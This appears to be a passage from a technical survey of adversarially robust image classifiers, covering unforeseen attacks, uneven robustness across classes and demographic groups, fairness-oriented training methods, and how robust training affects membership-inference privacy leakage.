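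On PACS, the average radius shrank by only about 6% in the unseen style. This average covers only correctly classified images, so it may understate the overall loss. Certified accuracy dropped four times as much at the unseen hospital as on PACS. Visual similarity did not predict the outcome. Photographs were the style least like the others by a standard measure of distance between image sets, but guarantees against horizontal and vertical shifts of the image were slightly stronger on photographs than on the training styles.

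### Attacks the model did not train against

For ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10, the six unforeseen attacks in *OODRobustBench* are:

- an ℓ∞ attack with a larger limit, 12/255
- an ℓ2 attack with a limit of 0.5
- StAdv, a spatial attack that shifts pixels slightly out of place
- ReColor, which changes the image's colours
- PPGD and LPA, two perceptual attacks, which limit the change in a neural network's internal features as an approximation of how different two images look to a person

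An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 49.4% ordinary robust accuracy averaged 45.5% against the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks but only 19.1% against the other four. Across all the models, Li and colleagues found that ordinary robust accuracy predicted robustness to larger ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and colour changes well, but predicted robustness to PPGD poorly. For LPA and the spatial attack, the R² was close to zero. A developer who raises ℓ∞ robustness can therefore expect some benefit against colour changes but almost none against spatial ones.

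The size of the pixel changes probably explains this. Moving a black-and-white edge by one pixel can change a pixel's value from 0 to 255, while ℓ∞ training covers changes of at most 8. The colour attack limits how far each colour can move, so it is much more like an ℓ∞ attack.

The ℓ2 models were tested against larger attacks, relative to their training limit, than the ℓ∞ models were, so their 42-point loss is not evidence that they adapt less well. They were trained with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, and the tests included an ℓ2 limit of 1 and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 input values by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 change of 1.74, more than three times the training limit.

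### Which methods do better than the line predicts

A method can improve robustness under shift by moving a model along the line or by lifting it above the line. Li and colleagues measure the lift with adversarial effective robustness, which is effective robustness calculated from robust accuracy instead of clean accuracy. The table shows the change in this measure, in points, for each intervention. The interventions in the first four rows change the data or the network, and those in the last four replace ordinary PGD adversarial training.

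| Intervention | Robust accuracy, original data | Above the line, shifted data | Above the line, unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra real images | 57.24% → 66.03% | 0.30 → 0.71 | −2.18 → −1.67 |
| TrivialAugment, on a vision transformer | 47.02% → 46.61% | 0.54 → 1.54 | 0.57 → 3.80 |
| Vision transformer instead of ResNet-152, on ImageNet | 43.62% → 45.90% | −1.26 → 1.51 | −3.47 → 0.98 |
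| Larger WideResNet | 60.88% → 64.82% | 0.35 → 0.42 | 0.36 → −1.22 |
| Variation regularisation | 52.42% → 49.92% | −0.61 → 1.47 | −2.84 → 6.55 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.52% → 53.84% | −0.88 → −0.72 | −1.94 → 16.22 |
| MMA | 38.98% → 41.86% | −0.39 → 0.02 | −1.27 → 10.74 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 66.03% → 69.50% | 0.71 → −1.03 | −1.67 → 9.41 |

For shifted data, no intervention in the table gains more than 3 points relative to the line, but they can still help. Extra real images raised robust accuracy on shifted data from 35.90% to 42.58%, almost entirely by making the model more robust in general. Conversely, the ImageNet vision transformer was well above the line, but its robust accuracy on shifted data was 18.01%, compared with 21.74% for a similarly sized ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

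The gains against unforeseen attacks are much larger. Variation regularisation limits how far different perturbations of the same image can move the network's internal features. It raised average robust accuracy against the six attacks from 26.47% to 34.70%, but clean accuracy fell from 86.52% to 72.72%. The other three training methods did not cause such a drop in clean accuracy, and Li and colleagues consider them promising.

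Two of these three are open to some doubt. Pang and colleagues' hypersphere embedding model had a calibration error of 70%, and Ding and colleagues' MMA model was unusually overconfident for a robust model. Extreme confidence, high or low, can make an attack fail without making the model harder to fool. Li and colleagues checked MM5 against AutoAttack, but that check doesn't cover the spatial, colour and perceptual attacks. Repeating those attacks after rescaling the models' logits would show how much of the gain is real.

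Resistance to corruption alone gives no protection against adversarial attacks. CARD-Deck, the top model on RobustBench's corruption leaderboard at the time, had 83.5% clean accuracy on shifted data but only 0.5% robust accuracy. A model trained against perceptual attacks averaged 48.4% robust accuracy against the four spatial, colour and perceptual attacks, compared with 19.1% for the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18. But the perceptually trained model had only 28.6% robust accuracy under the usual ℓ∞ attack, and it had trained on attacks similar to some of those in the test.

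## Do all classes and demographic groups gain equally?

The robust accuracy figures so far are averages over all the classes in a dataset, but robust accuracy varies widely between classes. One robust CIFAR-10 model has 66% accuracy on cars under attack but only 17% on cats. Adversarial training also widens the gaps in clean accuracy between classes. Whether more robust models have more even accuracy across classes depends on how we measure evenness and on what made the models more robust.

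### Two meanings of fairness

In research on robust models, "fairness" has two meanings. It can mean equal accuracy across the classes a model predicts, such as cats and cars, or equal treatment of groups of people, such as men and women.

A model can be fair across classes but unfair across demographic groups, or the reverse. Suppose a model predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan, and its predictions are correct for 90% of those who repay and 90% of those who don't. Its accuracy is the same for both classes, but it could still be 95% for men and 85% for women.

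Most of the evidence below concerns classes rather than demographic groups. Low accuracy on some classes, such as cats, is harmless, but on others it could matter. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car with high average accuracy whose weakest class is "human". An attacker can also target the weakest class, and the average then overstates the protection.

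### Clean and robust accuracy by class

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD adversarial training, using the usual ℓ∞ perturbation limit. The table shows the two easiest and the two hardest classes. The last column is the share of the robust model's correct answers that stay correct under a PGD attack.

| Class | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, robust | Robust accuracy, robust | Correct answers that survive |
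|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% | 70% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% | 63% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% | 46% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 27% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 23.5 points on cats but only 4.3 on cars, and it gave cats much less protection against attacks. The dataset has the same number of images of each class, so a shortage of cat images can't explain the difference. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern with a WideResNet, with ℓ2 training, with randomised smoothing and on the house numbers in SVHN.

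The paper's claim that this unevenness doesn't exist in standard models is too strong. Its standard model made about six times as many errors on cats as on cars (11.3% and 1.8%), and the robust model's ratio was slightly lower, at 5.7 (34.8% and 6.1%). Adversarial training roughly tripled both error rates, which widened the accuracy gap between the two classes from 9.5 points to 28.7.

*Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*, a follow-up by Benz, Zhang and colleagues, confirmed that the gap in clean accuracy between the best and worst classes is wider, in percentage points, for robust models. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 10.7 points for a standard ResNet-56 and 42.1 for a robust one. For a WideResNet-28-10, it was 9.0 and 19.6, so the size of the effect varies a good deal between networks. The ImageNet models showed the same tendency, though less strongly.

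### Why the harder class loses more

Robust models are less accurate on average, which could by itself widen the gap between classes. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues constructed a two-class example in which adversarial training barely changes average accuracy but still shifts errors onto the harder class.

Both classes follow Gaussian distributions centred at equal distances from zero, but one is more spread out and therefore harder to classify. In this version, an image has many features with the same mean. The best linear classifier weights them all equally, so the problem reduces to placing a threshold on a single number.

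Suppose the easy class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class is centred at +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier predicts the hard class for every value above the threshold.

1. The threshold with the fewest errors is where the two bell curves are equally high. Moving it slightly in either direction would then add as many errors on one class as it removed on the other. Here that point is −0.34.
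2. An attacker with a limit of 1 moves every value one unit towards the other class. The effect on errors is the same as if the centres were at −1 and +1.
3. At −0.34, the easy class's curve is now twice as high as the hard class's. Moving the threshold up removes about two errors on the easy class for each one it adds on the hard class.
4. The curves are equally high again at +0.24, so adversarial training moves the threshold there.

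| Threshold | Clean error, easy class | Clean error, hard class | Robust error, easy class | Robust error, hard class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 (standard training) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| +0.24 (adversarial training) | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

Adversarial training lowers the average robust error from 25.3% to 23.0%, but only the easy class becomes more robust. The hard class becomes less robust than it was under standard training. Clean error rises by 1.6 points on average and by nearly 7 points for the hard class.

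The threshold always moves in this direction. With centres at −m and +m, standard deviations σ and Kσ, and K greater than 1, the best threshold is

t = −m · (K² + 1)/(K² − 1) + K · √( 4m²/(K² − 1)² + 2σ² ln K/(K² − 1) )

This value falls as m grows. Adversarial training replaces m with m − ε, which raises the threshold and moves it towards the hard class.

The example shows that a wider gap can have causes other than lower average accuracy, but it differs from real networks in at least two ways. In the example, adversarial training improves clean accuracy on the easy class, whereas in Xu and colleagues' network it reduced clean accuracy even on cars and ships. A real network can also bend its decision boundary around a difficult class, which a single threshold cannot do.

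### What makes a class hard

Benz and colleagues looked for the cause of the differences between classes by varying the architecture and training settings but not the dataset. Changing the optimiser, learning rate schedule or weight decay made almost no difference to which classes did well. The pattern was also largely the same across architectures, particularly on photographs. It was even more consistent across five robust ImageNet models than across the standard models. Benz and colleagues concluded that the differences come from the data and not from the network or its training.

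A class may be hard when another class looks similar. In CIFAR-10, the network often confused cats and dogs, mistaking each for the other about equally often. CIFAR-100 allows a better test because its 100 classes are grouped into 20 broader categories of five. Most confusions occurred within a category, such as between two classes of people, and almost none occurred between people and reptiles.

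This fits the two-class example if we think of a hard class as one that overlaps with its neighbour. More cat images than car images lie close to a decision boundary, so a perturbation of a given size pushes more cat images across.

A model can have high accuracy on a class without recognising it well. When Benz and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the test images, a standard ResNet-56 became very accurate on one class because it was also assigning many images of other classes to it. The weakest class also changed, from cats under attack to dogs under most of the common corruptions.

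### Does more robustness make classes more even?

These results compare robust models with standard ones. For comparisons among robust models, two studies appear to give opposite answers.

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2022) varied only the size of the perturbations used in training. Larger perturbations raised average robust accuracy but made it less even across classes. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, tested with a single-step attack at 16/255, twice the usual limit. The standard deviations are the square roots of the reported variances.

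| Training limit | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average over classes | Standard deviation over classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% | 11.1 points |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% | 15.4 points |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% | 17.7 points |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% | 19.7 points |

Robust accuracy nearly doubled on ships but fell on cats and deer. Training against stronger attacks therefore made the two hardest of these classes easier to attack, as in the two-class example. Ma and colleagues report the same rise in variance for other networks, for TRADES and on CIFAR-100, and prove that it occurs for a linear classifier on two Gaussian classes.

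Croce and colleagues compared the ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 models in their library and found that models with higher robust accuracy generally performed more evenly across classes. The trend was strong and close to linear, and it also held for ℓ2 models. The main exception was MART, a variant of adversarial training, whose models were noticeably less even than others with about the same robust accuracy of 57%. The deer class lost an unusual amount of accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but not under ℓ2 attacks, so the threat model can affect which classes are weak.

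Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Croce and colleagues used the relative standard deviation (RSD), which is the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes divided by the average. If the average rises from 50% to 65% while the standard deviation stays at 12 points, the RSD falls from 0.24 to 0.18, although the spread between classes hasn't changed. A falling RSD therefore doesn't show that the weak classes are catching up in percentage points.

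In Ma and colleagues' own data, raising the training limit made a ResNet-18 much less even by standard deviation but much more even by RSD. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 16/255, raising the limit from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the standard deviation from 3.2 to 11.3 points. Average robust accuracy rose proportionally more, from 3.5% to 22.5%, so the RSD fell from 0.89 to 0.50.

Neither measure is very informative in this case. When average robust accuracy is 3.5%, no class can be far below average, so the standard deviation must be small. The ResNet-50 results are better evidence, because robust accuracy fell on two classes and the RSD rose from 0.39 to 0.48. But they come from a weak attack, so the true robust accuracies are lower.

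The studies also compare different things. Ma and colleagues changed only the training limit, whereas Croce and colleagues' models mostly share a limit and differ in architecture, training method and amount of data. Extra data might well help every class, while a larger limit helps the easy classes and hurts the hard ones. If so, both findings could be right, but testing this would require training one network with different amounts of data and comparing the results for each class.

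### Worst-class accuracy

Robust accuracy on the worst class is a simpler measure. It can reveal differences that the standard deviation and the RSD both miss, as in this invented example of two models with ten classes.

| Model | Robust accuracy by class | Average | Standard deviation | RSD | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nine classes at 60%, one at 20% | 56% | 12 points | 0.21 | 20% |
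| B | five classes at 68%, five at 44% | 56% | 12 points | 0.21 | 44% |

An attacker who can choose the class would succeed on 80% of images against model A and 56% against model B. Worst-class accuracy is therefore the most useful of these measures for security, though it ignores the other nine classes.

Measuring robust accuracy by class also requires enough test images in each class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 per class, which is plenty. RobustBench evaluates ImageNet models on 5,000 images, or about five for each of the 1,000 classes, so some classes would have a robust accuracy of zero by chance alone.

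Robust accuracy measured with attacks is also only an upper bound for each class, and the bound may be looser for some classes than for others. *GF-Score* (2026) proposes measuring the disparity between classes with certified robustness instead, which requires no attacks.

### Training for more even robustness

Equalizing clean accuracy across classes doesn't equalize robust accuracy. In the two-class example, a threshold of −0.67 gives both classes a clean error of 9.1%. But the easy class's robust error rises from 25.5% under standard training to 36.9%, and the average robust error rises from 25.3% to 28.6%. A fairness requirement based only on clean accuracy can therefore make a model easier to attack.

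Xu and colleagues deal with this by splitting robust error into clean error, on images the model misclassifies without any attack, and boundary error, on images it misclassifies only under attack. For cats, the robust error of 82.7% consists of 34.8 points of clean error and 47.9 points of boundary error. Their method, fair robust learning (FRL), starts from an already robust model and repeats these steps.

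1. Measure the clean and boundary error of each class on held-out images, 300 per class.
2. If a class's clean error exceeds the average by more than a tolerance, such as 5 points, give its clean loss more weight.
3. If its boundary error is too high, either give the boundary loss more weight ("reweight") or train that class against larger perturbations, up to 16/255 ("remargin").
4. Train the model further with the new settings.

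The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under a PGD attack at 8/255, with a tolerance of 5 points. Simple reweighting gives more weight to the class with the highest robust error, without separating that error into its two parts.

| Method | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, worst class | Robust accuracy, average | Robust accuracy, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
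| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.4% | 60.9% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| Simple reweighting | 80.8% | 71.7% | 41.8% | 19.9% |
| FRL, reweight | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| FRL, remargin | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| FRL, both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

Compared with PGD adversarial training, the combined method raises robust accuracy on the worst class by 13 points and lowers average clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Average robust accuracy also rises, probably because some classes now train against larger perturbations. On SVHN, the same method improved all four figures, though some of the gain may come from the additional training. The model still misclassifies about 70% of attacked images in its worst CIFAR-10 class.

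Reweighting alone helps less with robustness because it mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other. When Xu and colleagues gave more weight to boundary error on deer, it fell but clean error on deer rose. Training deer against larger perturbations lowered boundary error without raising clean error. Ma and colleagues found that using larger perturbations for every class made deer less robust, so a hard class seems to benefit when its perturbations are larger than those for the other classes.

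Benz and colleagues tried a simpler form of reweighting. After each update, they raised the weight of classes with below-average accuracy and lowered the weight of classes with above-average accuracy. The results were more even across classes, but average robustness was considerably lower.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, worst class | Robust accuracy, average | Robust accuracy, worst class | Robust accuracy, best class |
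|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, adversarial | 79.8% | 51.9% | 47.8% | 16.3% | 65.8% |
| ResNet-56, adversarial and reweighted | 76.5% | 70.5% | 39.2% | 27.0% | 51.8% |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial | 86.3% | 74.9% | 43.8% | 17.5% | 68.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial and reweighted | 80.7% | 77.7% | 34.3% | 20.9% | 46.5% |

On the WideResNet, the worst class gained 3.4 points of robust accuracy, while the average lost 9.5 and the best class lost almost 22. The classes therefore became more even mostly because the strong ones got worse. Reweighting a standard WideResNet also evened out the classes in this way, lowering average clean accuracy by 2.5 points and leaving the worst class at 89.0%.

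Protecting a single important class also lowers overall accuracy. In a standard ResNet-56, multiplying the weight of cats by 20 raised accuracy on them only from 83.7% to 84.6%. Multiplying the weight by 50 raised accuracy on cats to 93.1%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 80.2%.

Ma and colleagues add a penalty on the variance of the loss across classes. For a ResNet-18 trained and tested at 16/255, this reduced the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes from 11.3 to 10.3 points, with average robust accuracy almost unchanged at 22.8%. The method avoids the drawback of reweighting but only slightly narrows the gap between classes.

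Later methods adjust more of the training settings. *CFA* (2023) automatically chooses the perturbation size and regularisation strength for each class, and accounts for differences between classes when averaging the model's weights during training. The paper claims notable improvements in both overall robustness and fairness. Distance-aware training (DAFA) sets each class's loss weight and perturbation size according to how close it is to other classes, since a hard class competes mainly with similar classes.

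### When some classes are rare

Most real datasets, unlike CIFAR-10, have more examples of some classes than others. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) analyses this imbalance with a mixture of Gaussian classes and divides the effect of robustness into two parts. One lowers clean accuracy on all classes, and the other, which comes from the imbalance, widens the accuracy gap between classes beyond what standard training produces.

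Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, use the perturbations themselves to correct the imbalance. Like Xu and colleagues, they analyse where the decision boundary ends up. Consider a common class centred at −3 and a rare class centred at +3, each with a standard deviation of 1, where the common class has ten times as many examples. If the model is trained against perturbations of 0.5 on both classes, the best threshold is +0.46, closer to the rare class, because the same error rate produces ten times as many errors on the common class. Under an attack of that size, the error is 2.1% on the rare class and 0.15% on the common one.

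If training instead uses perturbations of 1.72 for the rare class, that class's attacked images extend further towards the common class, so the best threshold moves back to zero. Both classes then have a robust error of 0.6% under the original attack. The common class loses a little robustness, but the rare class gains more.

Their method, RobustLT, applies this to many classes. If K_y is the number of times more common the largest class is than class y, the training limit for class y is

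ε_y = (1 − α) · ε + α · ε · √(log K_y) / (average of √(log K) over all training images)

The average limit over the training images stays at ε, and α controls how much the classes differ. For the most common class, K is 1, so its logarithm is zero. With ε = 8/255 and α = 0.5, that class trains at 4/255 and the rarest classes train well above 8/255. The method also increases the perturbations gradually from zero early in training, which keeps the attacked images from changing too abruptly between steps.

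Zhang and colleagues tested it on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has ten times as many images as the rarest. The table shows the average robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack on the 80% of classes with the fewest images. RoBal and AT-BSL, two existing methods for imbalanced data, adjust the logits for how common each class is.

| Base method | Alone | With CFA | With DAFA | With RobustLT |
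|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 13.3% | 15.4% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| RoBal | 15.3% | 18.0% | 17.9% | 19.5% |
| AT-BSL | 18.8% | 21.4% | 22.1% | 23.3% |

RobustLT adds 3 to 4.6 points and does better than the two methods designed for balanced data. But AT-BSL alone does better than ordinary adversarial training with any of the three additions. Correcting the loss for class frequency therefore seems to matter more than adjusting the perturbations, and doing both works best.

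On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, RobustLT raised the average clean accuracy of ordinary adversarial training from 58.3% to 61.6%. DAFA raised it to 61.8%, but CFA lowered it to 56.8%, so a method that makes robustness more even on balanced data doesn't necessarily help when some classes are rare. RobustLT's benefit was smaller on a ResNet-18 than on the larger WideResNet, and setting α too high reduced robustness.

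### Groups of people

*How Robust is Your Fairness?* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes two common definitions of fairness between groups of people for a model that makes yes-or-no predictions. Demographic parity requires the model to predict yes equally often for both groups. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The distance from equalised odds is the sum of the differences between the groups in these two rates. If the false positive rates are 10% and 16% and the false negative rates are 20% and 25%, the distance is 11 percentage points.

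These definitions use only the model's predictions on unaltered inputs, so a model can satisfy them and still be less robust for one group. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020), by Nanda and colleagues, illustrates this with classifiers that have similar accuracy on every group but place the decision boundary much closer to one of them, so a small perturbation changes the prediction for many more members of that group.

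To detect this, we can measure the share of each group that is out of an attacker's reach and compare how quickly it falls as the attacker's limit grows. Suppose a model correctly classifies three members of each of two groups. Those in the first group are at distances of 4, 5 and 6 from the boundary, and those in the second are at distances of 1, 2 and 6. An attacker with a limit of 3 can't change any prediction in the first group but can change two of the three in the second.

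Such inequality can exist in a standard model, so adversarial training isn't necessarily the cause. Adversarial training generally moves the boundary away from the training examples, but the class results suggest that it may not do so equally for every group. Xu and colleagues warn that a robust face identification system could give ethnic communities different levels of safety, but they tested only CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so they are extrapolating from classes to people. People can also differ within a class, much as waterbirds on land differ from waterbirds on water, and an analysis by class would miss these differences.

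Wang, Hong and colleagues studied whether a model that treats groups fairly on its original data still does so after the data change. They trained models on US census data from before 1996, tested them on data from 2015, and measured how far the models were from equalised odds between men and women.

| Training | Census before 1996 | Census of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.45 | 14.65 |
| LAFTR | 11.96 | 14.80 |
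| Adversarial debiasing | 5.92 | 12.35 |
| Curvature matching | 4.77 | 8.20 |

LAFTR and adversarial debiasing both train against a second network that predicts a person's sex, and neither perturbs the inputs. On the newer data, LAFTR's advantage disappeared and adversarial debiasing lost most of its advantage. Curvature matching, the proposed method, kept more of its advantage by making the loss similarly curved for both groups. It matches curvature with respect to the weights, not the inputs, so we can't infer from this result whether a model trained to resist attacks would treat men and women more equally.

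Some direct evidence suggests that robustness can make text classifiers fairer. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes a study that trained classifiers to guarantee that certain word substitutions can't change their predictions. This certified training brought the models closer to equalised odds and to equality of opportunity, a weaker requirement that compares only people who should get a positive prediction. Combining the training with a method for reducing bias improved both robustness and fairness.

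## Do robust models reveal which examples they were trained on?

Membership inference means deciding whether a given example was in a model's training set. This can be sensitive information. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that the person was a patient there. (Model inversion, which reconstructs recognisable images of a class, is a different attack.)

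Adversarial training usually makes membership inference easier. In one careful comparison, an attacker could confidently identify two to three times as many training images from an adversarially trained model as from a standard one. Among robust models, however, greater robustness doesn't always mean greater leakage, and how much a model overfits seems to matter more.

### Guessing from right and wrong answers

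The simplest attack guesses that an image was in the training set if the model classifies it correctly. Suppose half of the attacker's images are members, meaning they come from the training set, and half come from the test set. A robust model with 99% training accuracy and 87% test accuracy gets 99% of the members right and 13% of the non-members wrong, so the attacker's guess is correct for 56% of the images. For a standard model with accuracies of 100% and 95%, it is correct for 52.5%. In general:

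attack accuracy = 50% + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

Random guessing is correct half the time, so researchers often report the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which attack accuracy exceeds 50%. The advantage is 0% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect attack. Here it is 12% for the robust model and 5% for the standard one. For this simple attack, the advantage always equals the generalization gap.

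The accuracies above are for two CIFAR-10 models by Madry and colleagues. The gap between training and test accuracy is much wider on attacked images. Under a PGD attack, their robust model classifies 96% of its training images correctly, but only 47% of test images. If the attacker perturbs every image before applying the same rule, the guess about whether an image was in the training set is correct for 74.5% of them.

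### Attacks on six defences

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) introduces two attacks that use perturbed inputs. Both use the model's confidence in the correct class, which carries more information than whether its answer is right. An existing attack guesses that an image was in the training set if the model's confidence on the unaltered image is above a threshold. The first new attack perturbs the image with PGD and applies the threshold to the confidence on the perturbed image. The second applies to models with a verifiable defence, which provides a lower limit on confidence over all allowed perturbations. It compares that limit with the threshold.

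These attacks work because robust training keeps the model's confidence stable around the training images, but this stability only partly carries over to new images. A perturbation therefore lowers confidence more on test images than on training images, which makes the two easier to tell apart. On a standard model, a perturbation drastically lowers confidence on both, so the original attack works better.

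Song and colleagues tested three kinds of adversarial training and three verifiable defences. For each dataset, the table shows the defence with the largest advantage. Yale Face contains photographs of 38 people, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Standard model | Robust model | Ratio | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 11.7% | 52.1% | 4.5 | Interval bound propagation (verifiable) |
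| Fashion-MNIST | 14.2% | 29.0% | 2.0 | PGD adversarial training |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 51.3% | 3.5 | PGD adversarial training |

These are worst cases because they come from the best attack on the defence that leaks the most, with the threshold that worked best on the target model. The detailed CIFAR-10 results vary more. The last two columns give attack accuracy. Distributional training is a variant that penalises large perturbations instead of forbidding them.

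| Training | Clean accuracy, training → test | Robust accuracy, training → test | Using clean images | Using perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% → 95.0% | 0% → 0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| PGD adversarial training | 100.0% → 87.3% | 96.1% → 46.6% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| Distributional | 100% → 90.1% | 40.6% → 25.9% | 67.2% | 64.2% |
| TRADES | 99.5% → 88.0% | 76.1% → 46.5% | 61.2% | 67.1% |

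The TRADES model is about as robust on test images as the PGD-trained one but reveals considerably less about which images it was trained on. Its robust accuracy on training images is 20 points lower, so it has overfitted less.

Song and colleagues write that all six defences increase the risk, but their Fashion-MNIST results include an exception. No attack on the three verifiably robust models was more than 52.7% accurate, compared with 57.1% for the standard model. The robust models had less than 90% accuracy even on their training images, and a model that fits its training images poorly behaves similarly on new ones. When the team trained verifiably robust models on only a fifth of CIFAR-10, which is easier to fit than the full set, these models revealed more about their training examples than a standard one.

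### What increases the leakage

Robust training makes a model depend more on individual training images. Song and colleagues removed 60 images from the training set, ten at a time, and retrained the models. Removing an image changed the robust model's confidence on that image more than it changed the standard model's.

Leakage also rose with the strength of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the best attack was 66.5% accurate at a perturbation limit of 2/255, 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255. Larger networks leaked more too. Song and colleagues compare adversarial training to adding many virtual images around each real one, and a network needs more capacity to fit them all.

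Training images are much easier to identify in some classes than in others. An attack that pushed each image towards each of the nine wrong classes in turn was 90.6% accurate at telling whether a cat image was in the training set, compared with 68.9% for cars. Cats also had the lowest robust accuracy of any class in Xu and colleagues' results, so the class least protected against adversarial attacks can also be the one whose training images are easiest to identify.

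A model can become more robust while leaking less about its training data. Song and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the model's logits similar on clean and adversarial images. On Yale Face, this raised robust test accuracy from 77.6% to 88.5% and lowered an attacker's accuracy at guessing whether an image was in the training set from 68.8% to 63.1%. The attacker's advantage over random guessing was still more than twice as large as it was against the standard model.

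Raising the softmax temperature also reduced leakage in their tests. This is probably weak protection, because an attacker who sees all the class probabilities can take their logarithms and reverse the scaling. It would also worsen the calibration of most robust models, which are already underconfident.

### When robust training can reduce the risk

Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved that in a simple setting, adversarial training can either raise or lower the risk that a model reveals which examples it was trained on. Hayes measured this risk by the loss gap, the average loss on test examples minus the average loss on training examples.

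Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and many features. Every feature is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, centred at μ for one class and −μ for the other. The classifier is linear, its weights have a maximum size, and its loss falls in proportion to how strongly it favours the correct label.

1. Standard training multiplies each feature by the label and averages the result over the n training examples. If the average is positive, the feature gets the maximum positive weight, and if it is negative, the maximum negative weight.
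2. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, an attacker can cancel up to ε of this average. A feature is then worth using only if the size of its average exceeds ε.
3. If ε is smaller than μ, adversarial training mostly drops features whose averages happened to be low in the training set and keeps those whose averages were high. The remaining features look more useful on the training set than they really are, so the loss gap widens.
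4. If ε is 2μ, very few features remain. The classifier has little opportunity to fit accidents of the training set, so the gap narrows.

For ε below μ, the gap is wider than under standard training once n exceeds (σ²/2με) · ln((μ + ε)/(μ − ε)). If μ and σ are 1 and ε is 0.5, two training examples are enough. With four examples and a maximum weight of 1, the gap per feature is 0.054 under standard training, 0.123 with ε = 0.5 and 0.027 with ε = 2. (Hayes's formula reverses the weights of the weak features, although setting them to zero gives a lower loss. The figures here use zero. The formula doubles the differences from standard training but doesn't change which gap is wider.)

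The favourable case is unrealistic because a perturbation of 2μ turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. Hayes acknowledges that the correct label could then change.

Hayes also trained ResNet-18 models on different amounts of CIFAR-10 data, using the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. With only 200 to 500 training images, the robust models resisted membership inference better than the standard ones. As the training set grew, leakage fell faster for standard models, and on the full dataset the robust models leaked more.

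### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In 2021, Croce and colleagues used confidence on attacked images to measure how much the models in their RobustBench library leak about which examples they were trained on. Leakage varied widely, and some robust models leaked less than the standard one. Leakage had no strong correlation with robust accuracy but closely followed the generalization gap.

Part of that relationship is arithmetic, since the simplest attack's advantage equals the gap. Confidence on attacked images added little to this baseline, and the same is true of Song and colleagues' PGD-trained model. Its robust accuracies alone give an attack accuracy of 74.7%, and using confidence raises this only to 75.7%. On clean images, confidence adds much more, raising attack accuracy from 56.4% to 74.9%.

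The gap varies so much because of robust overfitting. In a long training run, a model keeps getting better at classifying perturbed training images after its robust accuracy on test images has peaked. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that early stopping mitigates this. If a model has 60% robust accuracy on training images and 50% on test images when training stops, the simplest attack is 55% accurate on perturbed images. If training continues until those accuracies are 96% and 47%, the attack is 74.5% accurate. Stopping early therefore improves robustness and reduces leakage, which probably explains why many of the RobustBench models leaked less than earlier results would suggest.

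### Why average accuracy is misleading

All these results use the average accuracy of an attack, which is a poor measure of the risk to any individual. Consider two attacks that are both 50.05% accurate. One identifies 0.1% of the examples with certainty and guesses at random on the rest. The other is very slightly better than chance on every example, so it gives no reliable information about any of them.

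Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, measure an attack's detection rate, the share of training examples it identifies, when it wrongly flags one in a thousand examples that weren't used in training (a false positive rate of 0.1%). On standard CIFAR-100 models, an attack that uses a single confidence threshold had an average accuracy of 75.6% but a detection rate of 0.08%, below the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

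Such attacks fail at low false positive rates because models are also very confident on easy test images. A strict confidence threshold mostly selects easy images, whether or not they were in the training set. It misses unusual training images, which models are less confident on but more likely to memorise.

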